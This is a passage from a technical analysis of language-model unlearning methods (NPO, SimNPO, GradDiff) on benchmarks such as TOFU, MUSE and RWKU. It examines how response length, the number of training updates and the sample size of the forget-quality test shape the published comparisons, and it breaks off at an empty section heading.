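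The same distinction affects the evidence from weighted GradDiff. Maini and colleagues describe GA with an average over the tokens of each answer, and Fan and colleagues followed the TOFU implementation for their GradDiff baseline. If that code averaged within each answer, GradDiff would already divide by length, and the weighted version would add nothing. If it averaged over all the tokens in a batch, the weighting could produce the improvement that Fan and colleagues found.

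The meaning of $\beta$ also depends on whether the loss sums or averages log-ratios over tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a drop of 0.5 per token in log-probability, NPO gives a 100-token response a weight of 0.013. With the mean log-ratio in the same formula, the weight is 0.98, and NPO is little more than gradient ascent. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* uses a separate coefficient for its length-normalized loss for this reason. The defaults in PyTorch's public documentation differ in the same way, with $\beta$ set to 0.1 for DPO and 2.0 for SimPO, whose loss uses average log-probabilities.

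In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, the divisor is the number of tokens whose log-probabilities enter the sum, including the end-of-response marker if the program scores it. Counting the marker matters for very short responses because it raises the divisor from 2 to 3 for a two-token answer, but it makes almost no difference for a 100-token answer.

The choice should matter most on MUSE, where Dorna and colleagues limit forget texts to 2,048 tokens. With a summed log-ratio and $\beta = 0.1$, a text of that length would have a weight of only about 0.000055 after each token had lost 5% of its probability, so NPO would almost stop very early in unlearning. In Fan and colleagues' run on MUSE News, however, NPO cut verbatim memorization from 58.29 to 2.53. They used MUSE's own implementation, whose NPO formula differs from TOFU's, so this result does not test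 the summed loss on long texts.

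## What the loss and the metric imply about the amount of forget data

The forget loss is an average over the forget set, so the number of examples matters only indirectly. More examples usually mean more updates, a wider mix of examples in each update, and more training on retain data. They also change TOFU's forget quality, which is a p-value and therefore depends on sample size. If forget quality drops from a small forget set to a large one, the cause may be the loss, the length of training, or the score's dependence on sample size.

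### How many updates each set size gets

Maini and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both use batches of 32 question-answer pairs and measure training in epochs, where one epoch is one pass through the forget set. Zhang and colleagues unlearn for 10 epochs. With one retain pair drawn for every forget pair, that gives:

| Task | Forget pairs | Updates in 10 epochs | Retain pairs drawn | Retain pairs available |
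|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget01 | 40 | about 12 | 400 | 3,960 |
| Forget05 | 200 | about 62 | 2,000 | 3,800 |
| Forget10 | 400 | about 125 | 4,000 | 3,600 |

The exact number of updates depends on how the code handles an incomplete batch. Forget01's 40 pairs fill one batch and a quarter of another, so it gets 10 updates if the code drops the partial batch and 20 if the code runs it as a separate step.

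The tenfold difference follows from a rule of the benchmark. Maini and colleagues require the compute for unlearning to grow in proportion to the size of the forget set, so that forgetting a single person takes little. They concede that a linear rule may not be the best choice.

The rule affects how to interpret some of their results. They doubled training on the 1% task from 5 to 10 epochs, found that no baseline reached a p-value of 0.05, and concluded that continued unlearning does not help. But 10 epochs on 40 pairs is only about 12 updates, fewer than the 31 or so in 5 epochs on Forget05.

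Zhang and colleagues also set the learning rate schedule by epoch. They raised the rate during the first epoch and lowered it steadily afterwards, so the warm-up lasted about one update on Forget01 and twelve on Forget10. They scored the model after every update on Forget01 but only once per epoch on the larger tasks. A peak at the sixth update, when GA peaked on Forget01, would therefore have passed before the first measurement on Forget10.

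### The divergence theorem

Zhang and colleagues' theorem on how fast GA and NPO move away from the original model contains the set size explicitly. Its setting is logistic regression, a simple classifier with two labels and one weight vector $\theta$. Let $n$ be the number of forget examples, $\eta$ the learning rate and $t$ the number of updates. Up to constants that do not depend on $n$ or $t$, the distances are

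$$\text{GA:}\;\; \|\theta^{(t)}-\theta_{init}\| \sim \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{NPO:}\;\; \|\theta^{(t)}-\theta_{init}\| \sim \sqrt{n}\,\log\!\left(1+c\,\frac{\eta t}{n}\right)$$

Distance grows linearly with the number of updates $t$ under GA but only logarithmically under NPO. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared changes in the model's scores for the $n$ forget examples. Dividing it by $\sqrt{n}$ gives the typical change for one example, which is proportional to $\eta t/n$ under GA and to $\log(1+c\,\eta t/n)$ under NPO.

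A larger forget set brings more updates, but the theorem does not imply that these must make GA do worse. With $E$ epochs and a batch size of $B$, the number of updates is $t = En/B$, so $\eta t/n = \eta E/B$, which does not depend on the set size $n$. Each example in Forget10 therefore moves as far as each example in Forget01, whichever loss is used. Only the total over all examples grows, by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, for both GA and NPO.

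The cancellation requires the inputs of different forget examples to be almost orthogonal, so that unlearning one hardly affects the others. The theorem limits the overlap between any two examples to a constant divided by $n$, which makes the condition ten times stricter for Forget10 than for Forget01. TOFU is unlikely to meet it, because GPT-4 wrote all the answers from one prompt template and each author has 20 of them.

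A small calculation, which is not in Zhang and colleagues' work, shows what overlap does. Split the gradient of each forget example into a part $c$ that all TOFU answers share and a part $u_i$ of its own. After $E$ epochs of GA with plain gradient steps, the total movement is roughly

$$\frac{\eta E}{B}\Big(n\,c+\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i\Big)$$

The shared part grows in proportion to $n$, while the sum of the individual parts grows only with $\sqrt{n}$ if they point in unrelated directions. Going from 40 to 400 examples therefore multiplies the shared part by 10 and the sum of the individual parts by about 3.2. Answers about the authors to be retained have the same shared part, so a larger forget set damages them more, even though the examples' individual parts affect each of these answers no more than before.

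The mix of authors in each batch has a similar effect. A batch of 32 holds about 16 pairs per author on Forget01 but fewer than two on Forget10, so details specific to any one author make up less of each update on Forget10. Maini and colleagues saw damage consistent with this account when they ran GradDiff on Forget05. Word overlap with the correct answers fell fastest for the other invented authors and more slowly for real authors, while answers about world facts hardly changed.

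In the extreme case, all forget examples share a single direction, and every update pushes all of them. The change per example is then proportional to $\eta t$ for GA and to $\log(1+c\,\eta t)$ for NPO, with no factor of $n$ to cancel the extra updates from a larger forget set. If $c\,\eta = 1$, going from 12.5 to 125 updates multiplies the change by 10 for GA and by 1.9 for NPO. NPO's advantage on large sets would come from such overlap, which the proof excludes. This advantage would also be smaller early in training, when the logarithm is still nearly linear.

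The theorem also assumes no more forget examples than weights, updates computed on the whole forget set, plain gradient descent and no retain loss, and real unlearning breaks these conditions. The first assumption seems not to matter much, because GA still drifted away from the retrained model on the retain data in Zhang and colleagues' synthetic test, which had 200 forget examples and 128 trainable weights. NPO with a retain loss drifted slowly and then levelled off in one version of the test, where its learning rate was ten times that of GA.

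The optimizer is a more serious difference, because if NPO's gradients all shrink together, AdamW's rescaling partly undoes the shrinking. A retain loss limits this effect because its gradients don't shrink along with NPO's. In practice, NPO did slow down. On Forget10, Zhang and colleagues found that the NPO model's outputs diverged from the original model's much more slowly than the GA model's did, and that the divergence leveled off after several epochs. The falling learning rate would flatten any divergence curve, but GA's divergence exploded under the same schedule.

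### What the retain data change

Each forget example is paired with one retain example, so the balance within each update is the same for every set size, but the total amount of retain training grows with the forget set. On Forget01, the 400 draws from the retain set cover at most a tenth of its pairs, while on Forget10 there are more draws than pairs. A longer run can therefore do more damage, but it also includes more retain training to repair it.

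The effect of the extra updates depends on the forget loss. GradDiff's forget term never weakens, so its gradient opposes the retain gradient through every additional update. NPO's forget term weakens as training proceeds, so a large forget set gives NPO a longer final stretch of training mostly on retain data.

The retain loss should also matter more as the forget set grows, because it opposes the shared part of the gradient, which grows fastest. Zhang and colleagues observed this, and in their tests on 50% and 90% of TOFU they raised the retain coefficient to 5 and 12. With 90% to forget, only 400 retain pairs are left, and TOFU uses these same pairs to test what the model has retained. One-to-one pairing over 10 epochs would train the model on each of them about 90 times, so high utility on this task is weaker evidence of retention than it would be on Forget10.

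Repairing utility can also undo the forgetting. Maini and colleagues describe GradDiff runs in which model utility first dropped sharply while forget quality improved, and then utility recovered while forget quality declined. They attribute this to an unstable balance between the two losses. Training for a fixed number of epochs may end at a different point in this cycle for each forget set size.

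### Why forget quality depends on the number of questions

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test behind forget quality turns the largest gap between the two models' cumulative truth-ratio distributions into a p-value. This gap, $D$, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With $n$ truth ratios from one model and $m$ from the other, the definition in Maini and colleagues' appendix rejects the hypothesis of equal distributions at significance level $\alpha$ when

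$$D > \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{\alpha}{2}}\;\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

The p-value is the smallest $\alpha$ at which this holds. Both models answer the same questions, so $n = m$, and solving for $\alpha$ gives

$$p \approx 2\,e^{-nD^2}$$

*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) states the same approximation. The number of questions sits in the exponent, so it has a very large effect. The figures below are new calculations from the formula, not published results:

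| Questions per model | p-value for a gap of 0.2 | Gap at which p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 0.00001 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

A gap of 0.2 passes easily on Forget01 but fails by a wide margin on Forget05 and Forget10. To reach the usual threshold of 0.05, a model must be three times as close to the retrained model on Forget10 as on Forget01.

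The table includes a row for 300 questions because Zhang and colleagues score at most 300 randomly chosen question-answer pairs, so their Forget10 results use only 300 of the 400 questions. For larger forget sets, they reuse the Forget10 questions because TOFU has reworded and false answers only for those. The sample size is therefore the same for Forget10 and all larger sets, which makes the p-values comparable in that respect, but the questions cover a smaller share of the forget set as it grows.

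A larger sample makes the test more sensitive to small shifts, and with 4,000 questions per model, a gap of only 0.031 would fail. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) is therefore wrong to argue that the 0.05 threshold avoids too much sensitivity to minor shifts with a dataset of 4,000 instances. The sample in TOFU is also the forget set, not the whole dataset.

Published scores show how misleading the p-value can be. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports forget quality for many methods on Forget01 and Forget05. Reversing the exact form of the test gives the gaps behind its p-values, here for a model with about 1 billion parameters:

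| Loss | p-value, Forget01 | Gap, Forget01 | p-value, Forget05 | Gap, Forget05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.0068 | 0.375 | 0.00000008 | 0.29 |
| SimNPO | 0.029 | 0.325 | $1.3\times10^{-13}$ | 0.385 |
| NPO | 0.0030 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.115 |

The gaps are approximate because the published values are averages over five runs. On Forget05, DPO's p-value is more than 80,000 times lower, even though its distribution is closer to the retrained model's. SimNPO's gap widens moderately, while its p-value falls by 11 orders of magnitude.

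The paper says that the larger sample gives the test more power, "so all p-values decrease". However, NPO's p-value increases. NPO trained for 10 epochs on both tasks, so it had about five times as many updates on Forget05, which may be why its gap shrank so much. NPO also lost a good deal of utility.

In one case from the same work, the gap did not change between tasks. GRUN, which trains a gate and an edit to the model's internal representations, produced completely separated distributions on both tasks when combined with GA. Its p-value was $1.9\times10^{-23}$ on Forget01 and $1.9\times10^{-119}$ on Forget05, the lowest values the test can give with 40 and 200 questions.

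The same pattern holds for small gaps. *Nullify* (2026) steers a model's internal activations without training, so the number of updates cannot affect its results. Its forget quality is 0.96 on Forget05 and 0.58 on Forget10, which correspond to gaps of 0.05 and 0.055.

### Fair comparisons across set sizes

To separate the amount of data from the amount of training, an experiment has to give every forget set the same number of updates. On TOFU, 125 updates take 100 epochs on Forget01, 20 on Forget05 and 10 on Forget10. The learning-rate schedule and the timing of measurements should also be set by updates rather than epochs. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) needed more than 70 epochs on a random 1% of one forget set to match one epoch on the full set, and the two runs take a similar number of updates.

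The drawback of equal updates is that the model sees each Forget01 pair ten times as often as each Forget10 pair. If forget examples hardly affected each other, equal epochs would be fairer, because training would change the model's response to every example by the same amount. The more the examples affect each other, the stronger the case for equal updates. Running both would show how large this effect is in a given set.

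The score needs a similar correction. Reporting $D$ next to the p-value removes most of the dependence on sample size. *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (2024) already reports both, along with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to become the other. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, use $D$ to measure differences between models. A distance also helps compare successful models. Pal and colleagues avoided TOFU because its p-value distinguishes poorly between methods once it exceeds 0.1. With 40 questions, the p-value exceeds 0.1 whenever $D$ is below about 0.27.

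$D$ depends somewhat on sample size, because chance alone produces larger gaps in small samples. For two independent samples from the same distribution, the average gap is about 0.19 with 40 values each and 0.06 with 400. Maini and colleagues compared pairs of models retrained without different shares of the data, using questions that neither model had trained on. Their p-values imply gaps of 0.10 and 0.15 with 40 questions, and 0.06 with 200. The simplest remedy is to repeatedly draw 40 questions at random from each larger forget set and average the gaps.

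That would also avoid a problem with the p-value. The test assumes two independent samples, but in TOFU both models answer the same questions. A question that is hard for one model is probably hard for the other, which tends to make the gap smaller than it would be between independent samples and the p-value too high.

The Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two distributions over their whole range, may work better still. In *CLEAR* (2024), researchers trained ten models on growing shares of a dataset and compared each with the model trained on all of it. The p-value did not improve steadily as the share grew. It was the same at 10% and 20%, and out of order between 60% and 80%. The Jensen–Shannon distance did improve steadily, and *CLEAR* adopted it. Switching from the p-value to $D$ would not have helped, because the two always rank models in the same order when the number of questions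 is fixed. But with only one model per share, chance could explain the p-value's uneven improvement.

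## Controlled experiments on short and long responses

In the toy model, NPO forgets responses of moderate length faster than short ones, while SimNPO forgets both at the same rate. Fan and colleagues tested this on TOFU and on artificial sequences. The results were mostly in the predicted direction, but on TOFU length had a small effect. How strongly the model had memorized an answer mattered much more.

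### The two halves of Forget05

Fan and colleagues unlearned Forget05 with NPO, sorted its 200 answers by length, and scored the two halves separately. Forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half. They conclude that NPO is ineffective at unlearning short responses.

That claim is too strong, because the test does not distinguish the NPO model from the retrained one on either half. Both p-values are far above 0.05, the usual threshold for successful forgetting. With 100 questions in each half, they correspond to gaps of about 0.11 and 0.09 between the truth-ratio distributions of the unlearned and retrained models. These gaps differ by two questions in a hundred, and both are smaller than the average gap of about 0.12 expected between two independent samples of 100 values from the same distribution.

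The halves may differ in more than length. Many TOFU questions have yes-or-no answers, as *Unlearning That Lasts* points out, and these may not be spread evenly between the halves. A short answer may also consist mostly of the fact, while a long one contains more connecting words that any fluent model would predict. A cleaner experiment would state the same facts in short and long wordings.

Fan and colleagues also found that retraining the unlearned model on the shortest fifth of the answers undid more of NPO's unlearning than retraining on a random fifth, while SimNPO resisted both.

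### Gradient weight and length during training

Fan and colleagues also plotted the gradient weight of every Forget05 answer against its length at epochs 1, 2, 3 and 10. NPO's weights were fairly uniform at first and spread out later. SimNPO's weights were larger for short answers during the first two epochs and more even afterwards. The researchers interpret this as SimNPO working on the hard examples first.

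Both patterns follow from the formulas, whether or not short answers are harder to forget. The plotted SimNPO weight includes the factor $1/|y|$, so it starts higher for short answers, and the differences shrink as all the weights approach zero. Length affects NPO's weights only once training has changed the model. The plots confirm that the losses work as designed, but they are not evidence about which answers are harder to forget.

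### Unlearning artificial sequences

A second experiment replaces text with Markov chains, random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. This lets Fan and colleagues set the length of every sequence and compare the model's predictions with the true probabilities.

There are ten states. The retain sequences move mostly among states 1, 2 and 3, the first forget group among 4, 5 and 6, and the second among 7, 8 and 9. From any of its own three states, a chain moves to each of those three with probability about 0.27 and to each of the other seven with probability about 0.03. From any other state, it moves to each of the ten with equal probability.

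Fan and colleagues generated 10,000 retain sequences of 20 tokens each and two forget groups of 5,000 sequences each, one with 20 tokens per sequence and the other with 5. They set aside a fifth of them for testing. They trained a small four-layer GPT-2 model on all three groups, then unlearned the two forget groups together for 50 steps with four sequences per step.

The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. It should be high on the forget groups and low on the retain sequences. The retrained model scored 0.44 on the short forget group. At that level, NPO had damaged the retain sequences more than SimNPO had. SimNPO's trade-off between forgetting and retention also differed less between the two lengths than NPO's did.

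This experiment is better evidence than the TOFU split, because its two forget groups have the same structure and differ only in length and in which states they use. It still does not show that SimNPO treats short and long sequences equally. A new calculation from the transition probabilities, which assumes the model has learned the chains perfectly, shows that SimNPO initially pushes down the average token probability about three times as hard on short sequences as on long ones. That average is about 0.14 on a forget sequence, and at such a low value SimNPO's weight is roughly proportional to its fourth power, because the experiment used $\beta = 4$. Averages over 5 tokens vary more than averages over 20, and the fourth power gives extra weight to the short sequences with unusually high averages.

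NPO's initial pull is four times as strong on the long sequences, whereas SimNPO at first favours the short ones. This difference may partly explain SimNPO's advantage on the short group.

### Length weighting without a falling weight

The closest test of length normalization on TOFU compares GradDiff with weighted GradDiff, which divides each answer's forget gradient by the answer's length. Neither loss has a reference model or a weight that falls during training.

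GradDiff's forget quality on Forget05 was only 3.6 × 10⁻⁹, or a gap of about 0.32. The weighted version did much better, and Fan and colleagues found that full SimNPO came even closer to the retrained model, so the falling weight also seems to help.

However, dividing by length both changes the balance between short and long answers and makes the whole forget term smaller relative to the retain term. A weaker forget term could have improved GradDiff even if every answer had been the same length. To separate the two effects, one could divide every forget gradient by the same number, such as the average answer length. If that worked as well as dividing each gradient by the length of its own answer, the balance between short and long answers would not be the cause of the improvement.

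### Reference model bias

Fan and colleagues attribute NPO's uneven forgetting to what they call reference model bias. NPO measures progress by how far the model has moved from its original state. But examples start at different distances from the point where they count as forgotten, so pushing them all equally far takes the closest ones too far and may leave the furthest ones insufficiently forgotten. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, they add that comparison with the original model can be misleading about how well each example has been unlearned.

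They count long answers and weakly memorized answers as easy to forget, and short answers and strongly memorized answers as hard. The length result could therefore be due only to differences in memorization. If the model had memorized the short answers more strongly, they would be harder to forget even if length itself had no effect.

To test memorization directly, Fan and colleagues divided Forget05 into two equal parts drawn from the same distribution. They fine-tuned the original model on the retain set and the first part only, then unlearned both parts.

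| Measure | Original | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality, memorized part | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Forget quality, other part | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Model utility | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

With 100 questions in each part, NPO's gap from the retrained model was at least 0.25 on the memorized part and about 0.12 on the other. SimNPO's gap was about 0.10 on both. NPO's two gaps differed by at least 0.13, compared with 0.02 in the length experiment. A modest difference in memorization between short and long answers could therefore account for the whole difference in the length experiment.

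In the table, the original model scored only 0.01 on the part it had not been trained on, although it should have resembled the retrained model there. Perhaps the two parts included questions about the same authors, so that training on one taught the model something about the other. NPO's forget quality of zero could mean that it forgot either too little or too much. Fan and colleagues suspect too little, but NPO damaged utility more than SimNPO did, so it may have forgotten too much.

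### Does NPO give memorized answers less weight?

NPO's gradient weight depends only on the ratio between an answer's probabilities under the current model and the reference model, so it starts at 1 for every answer, however high its probability under the reference model. Fan and colleagues make the same point when they criticize NPO for starting with weights near 1 regardless of difficulty. But they explain the memorization result by saying that a high reference probability makes the weight smaller, which contradicts this point at the start of training.

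NPO can still be slower to forget memorized answers, because its weight multiplies a gradient that is smaller for high-probability tokens. Under a softmax, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is $1-p$. This is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.7 for a token with a probability of 0.3, so NPO initially pushes the less likely token's score down 70 times as hard. SimNPO has the same $1-p$ factor but gives the less likely token a smaller weight, which reduces the ratio to about 7 when $\beta = 2.5$.

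A second imbalance appears later. Suppose two 20-token answers start with average token probabilities of 0.99 and 0.3, and every token's log-probability falls by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, NPO's weight is then 0.24 for both, but their average token probabilities are 0.36 and 0.11. The retrained model's average on Forget05 was 0.15, so the first answer needs more unlearning, while the second has already been unlearned too much.

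This supports the general idea of reference model bias, but not the stated mechanism. NPO fails to give less weight to answers the model hardly knew, but it does not start by giving memorized answers less weight.

### Normalization and the reference model

SimNPO changes NPO by averaging over tokens instead of summing and by dropping the reference model. Comparing the two losses cannot show which change helps. Separating the effects of the two changes would take two more losses, one that keeps the reference model and averages the log-ratio, and one that drops the reference model and keeps the sum.

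Judging by the formulas, averaging seems to matter most for the usual TOFU task. The original model gives the forget answers an average probability of 0.99. If every token in a 25-token answer has that probability, the whole answer has a probability of 0.78, and raising this to the power of 0.1 gives 0.975. If NPO used 1 in place of the reference probability, its starting weight would be 0.99 instead of 1. Dropping the reference alone would therefore hardly change NPO's effect on well-memorized answers, but it would matter for the answers in the memorization experiment that the model had not been trained on.

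Another run of the Markov-chain study comes close to isolating the effect of the reference model. Fan and colleagues left the second forget group out of the original training and made every sequence 20 tokens long, so dividing by length could not favour any of them. At this length, NPO with a $\beta$ of 1.0 has the same gradient as length-normalized NPO with a $\beta$ of 20, apart from a constant factor that the AdamW optimizer largely cancels.

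When both methods damaged the retain sequences equally, NPO forgot the two groups less evenly than SimNPO did. This supports dropping the reference model when a forget set mixes familiar and unfamiliar material, but it is not evidence about the effect of response length.

The second run also shows how much the results depend on tuning $\beta$, which Fan and colleagues chose by grid search. NPO's best value rose from 0.2 in the length experiment to 1.0 in this run, while SimNPO's stayed at 4.

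### Comparisons by other researchers

Fan and colleagues trained NPO for up to 20 epochs on Forget05 and SimNPO for 10, and they searched different ranges for the retain weight. Other researchers have compared the losses under different conditions and found mixed results.

The most negative result for SimNPO comes from *Unlearning That Lasts*, which introduces a competing method called JensUn. One of its tests uses 100 questions about little-known historical facts, such as details of the Cod Wars, with names, dates and places as answers. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails on every one of 15 paraphrases, with and without other questions in the prompt. The results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters were:

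| Measure | Original | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget questions still answered (%) | 76.0 | 6.0 | 32.0 |
| Retain questions answered (%) | 60.1 | 44.8 | 50.4 |
| Variety of wording (higher is better) | 637 | 447 | 101 |
| Win rate against the original model | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

SimNPO forgot less and kept more of the retain facts, but it became extremely repetitive. This is a large loss of utility, but the missing reference model may not be the cause, since NPO has one and also lost a lot of quality. NPO's reference only weakens the push away once the model has moved, and does not pull the model back towards its original state. SimNPO's weight also weakens the push, using a fixed standard in place of the original model.

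SimNPO's weaker forgetting may have another cause. Models probably memorize facts from pretraining less firmly than TOFU answers, which they have just seen in several epochs of fine-tuning. SimNPO gives less weight to text with low token probabilities, so its early updates on the pretraining facts may have been small.

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, gave every method the same tuning budget of 50 search trials with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Forget10. They then adjusted only the learning rate for an 8-billion-parameter model. They counted a question as forgotten only if the model failed on all rephrasings of it.

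NPO led to more forgetting than SimNPO in the small model but less in the large one. The small model answered 41% of the forget questions after NPO and 57% after SimNPO, while the large model answered 52% after NPO and 31% after SimNPO. Accuracy on the retain questions differed by about one percentage point in each case. On the two smaller forget sets, NPO was still better with the small model, and the two losses performed nearly equally with the large one. These are single runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that either loss is better in every setting.

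The selected settings differ enough between methods that a comparison with shared settings could be unfair. On TOFU, the selected retain weight was 34 times the forget weight for NPO, but only 0.86 times for SimNPO. This fits the prediction that a summed loss needs a stronger retain term. The selected margin $\gamma$ for SimNPO was just 0.03, close to the zero that Fan and colleagues recommend.

### Answers of a few tokens

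Length normalization has no effect on a one-token answer, because the sum and the average are the same. If the original model is also nearly certain of the answer, NPO and SimNPO have almost the same gradient at equal $\beta$.

In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) used answers close to this limit. They tried to make models unlearn claims from scientific papers, using multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and assertion–reason questions. In the last format, the model judges whether an assertion and a reason are true and whether the reason explains the assertion, so its answers are usually longer than a letter or "True". They set $\beta$ to 0.3 for both losses and added a retain loss to each.

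They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims and unlearned one set at a time. For the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, Paul and colleagues report these error rates on the questions used for unlearning:

| Question format | NPO, first set | SimNPO, first set | NPO, second set | SimNPO, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 5.1% | 9.4% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| True or false | 34.7% | 37.6% | 46.5% | 11.9% |
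| Fill in the blank | 19.7% | 26.0% | 19.7% | 23.6% |
| Assertion–reason | 18.8% | 45.3% | 12.4% | 15.3% |

NPO caused 7 times as many errors on true-or-false questions as on multiple-choice questions in the first set, and over 30 times as many in the second. Response length cannot explain this difference, since a multiple-choice answer is one letter and a true-or-false answer is one word. A true-or-false answer may be easier to flip because it has only one alternative.

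NPO and SimNPO were expected to behave alike on one-word answers and differently on longer ones. The first set fits this expectation, but the second does not, because NPO was far more effective than SimNPO on true-or-false questions. Differences in training settings may be the reason. SimNPO's learning rate was twice NPO's in both sets, and in the second set the runs also differed in the number of epochs and the retain weight.

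Results from other runs were just as mixed. When Paul and colleagues updated all of OLMo's weights, SimNPO reduced exact-match accuracy on the first set from 94% to 65%, compared with 75% for NPO, and preserved more of the knowledge the model was meant to retain. When they used a Llama model and trained only a small number of added weights, NPO did better on the first set, reducing accuracy to 70%, compared with 82% for SimNPO.

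### Paragraphs and documents

For texts of several hundred tokens, the toy model predicts that NPO will slow down long before each token becomes much less probable. SimNPO should not have this problem.

RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge about real public figures, is a partial test. Its forget set consists of paragraphs, while its scores come from separate questions. Yüce and colleagues and *Unlearning That Lasts* both removed ten people at once from the same small Phi-3 model:

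| Measure | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Forget questions still answered, Yüce and colleagues | 44.4% | 40.9% |
| Retain questions answered, Yüce and colleagues | 40.1% | 46.2% |
| Forget questions still answered, *Unlearning That Lasts* | 50.4% | 42.7% |
| Retain questions answered, *Unlearning That Lasts* | 38.0% | 45.6% |

SimNPO did better on both measures in both comparisons, by 3.5 to 8 percentage points. On fill-in-the-blank questions, *Unlearning That Lasts* found almost no difference in forgetting, with 55.4% for NPO and 54.2% for SimNPO. General response quality was also similar, with win rates of 0.48 and 0.47 against the original model. Dropping the reference therefore does not generally cause the collapse that SimNPO showed on the historical facts.

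The tuning by Yüce and colleagues fits the idea that SimNPO needs a stronger push on less familiar text. They used a search to choose a margin of 1.5 and a $\beta$ of 2.59 on RWKU. For a text with an average token probability of 0.3, this margin raises SimNPO's starting weight from about 0.08 to 0.33.

The MUSE results are less clear. On News, Fan and colleagues found almost the same verbatim memorization after both losses, 2.53 for NPO and 2.34 for SimNPO. SimNPO reduced knowledge of the articles further, to 44.84 compared with 56.93 for NPO, and preserved slightly more of the knowledge meant to be retained. On Books, both losses reduced verbatim and knowledge memorization to zero, but SimNPO preserved about twice as much of the knowledge meant to be retained, 48.27 compared with 23.71. Fan and colleagues chose the best epoch for SimNPO after seeing the scores, but used the benchmark's own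 setup for NPO.

The WMDP experiment matches the training settings of NPO and SimNPO more closely. The forget set is plain text about biosecurity, and the code is adapted from TOFU's NPO code. Both losses ran for 125 steps with the same retain weight and the same search ranges for $\beta$ and the learning rate. With either loss, accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 65% to 26%, about the level of random guessing. SimNPO kept slightly more general knowledge, but MMLU accuracy still fell well below the original 59%, to 48% with SimNPO and 44% with NPO.

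NPO can therefore forget long texts when its settings are suitable. The search range for $\beta$ on WMDP went down to 0.05, and a small $\beta$ makes a long text's weight vanish later. None of these benchmarks compares short and long documents on the same subject. If a program cuts all the texts to the same length, as it may when documents exceed a token limit, length normalization cannot change their relative weights.

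## Benchmark results as the forget set grows

Published forget-quality scores for NPO usually drop from TOFU's 1% task to its 10% task, but part of the drop comes from the larger number of questions in the test. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) provides a control by also reporting scores for a Llama 3 model before any unlearning. Its forget quality was 0.0013 on Forget01, 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ on Forget05 and 1.8 × 10⁻²¹ on Forget10, although the gap between its truth-ratio distribution and the retrained model's hardly changed, at 0.425, 0.41 and 0.40.

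These gaps and the ones that follow are new calculations from the published p-values, based on 40 questions for Forget01, 200 for Forget05 and 300 for Forget10. TOFU has 400 questions for Forget10, but the published p-values fit a sample of 300, the limit that Zhang and colleagues set.

### From 1% to 10% in the NPO and SimNPO studies

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to unlearn each of the three sets for 10 epochs at the same learning rate, so Forget10 got about ten times as many updates as Forget01. They averaged five runs and compared methods at the epoch where each reached its highest forget quality. On Forget01, all three versions of NPO reached nearly perfect forget quality and kept about as much utility as the other methods. On Forget05, only versions of NPO exceeded the passing threshold of 0.05 for forget quality. On Forget10, only NPO with a retain loss passed while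 preserving utility well.

Choosing the best epoch makes every method look better, especially GA, whose score peaks briefly and then collapses. It also requires comparing against a retrained model, which someone handling a real deletion request would not have.

Fan and colleagues used the same model, added a retain loss to both NPO and SimNPO, and tuned each loss separately for Forget05 and Forget10:

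| Measure | NPO, 5% | NPO, 10% | SimNPO, 5% | SimNPO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Gap from the retrained model | 0.065 | 0.08 | 0.045 | 0.07 |
| Model utility | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Probability of correct answers, retain set | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

NPO's forget quality fell by 0.50, but its gap grew by only about 0.015. If the gap had stayed at 0.065, the larger sample alone would have lowered forget quality to about 0.55. SimNPO's gap grew by about 0.025, from a lower starting point. The average truth ratios are consistent with this. NPO's was 0.03 above the retrained model's at both sizes, while SimNPO's was equal to the retrained model's at the smaller size and 0.04 above it at the larger.

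All of these gaps are small. Two independent samples from the same distribution would differ by about 0.09 on average with 200 questions and 0.07 with 300, so the lower scores on Forget10 are weak evidence that either loss forgets less well there.

SimNPO's utility on Forget10 matched the original model's 0.62. Most of the improvement over Forget05 came from the retain set, where the probability of correct answers rose from 0.56 to 0.76. Training settings may explain the improvement. SimNPO ran for 10 epochs on both tasks, so it had twice as many updates and twice as much retain training on Forget10. Fan and colleagues also searched higher values of $\beta$ for Forget10, which make the forget gradient fade sooner.

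NPO ran for up to 20 epochs on Forget05 and 10 on Forget10, or at most about 125 updates on each. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing set sizes with equal updates, and it resulted from tuning.

### From 20% to 90%

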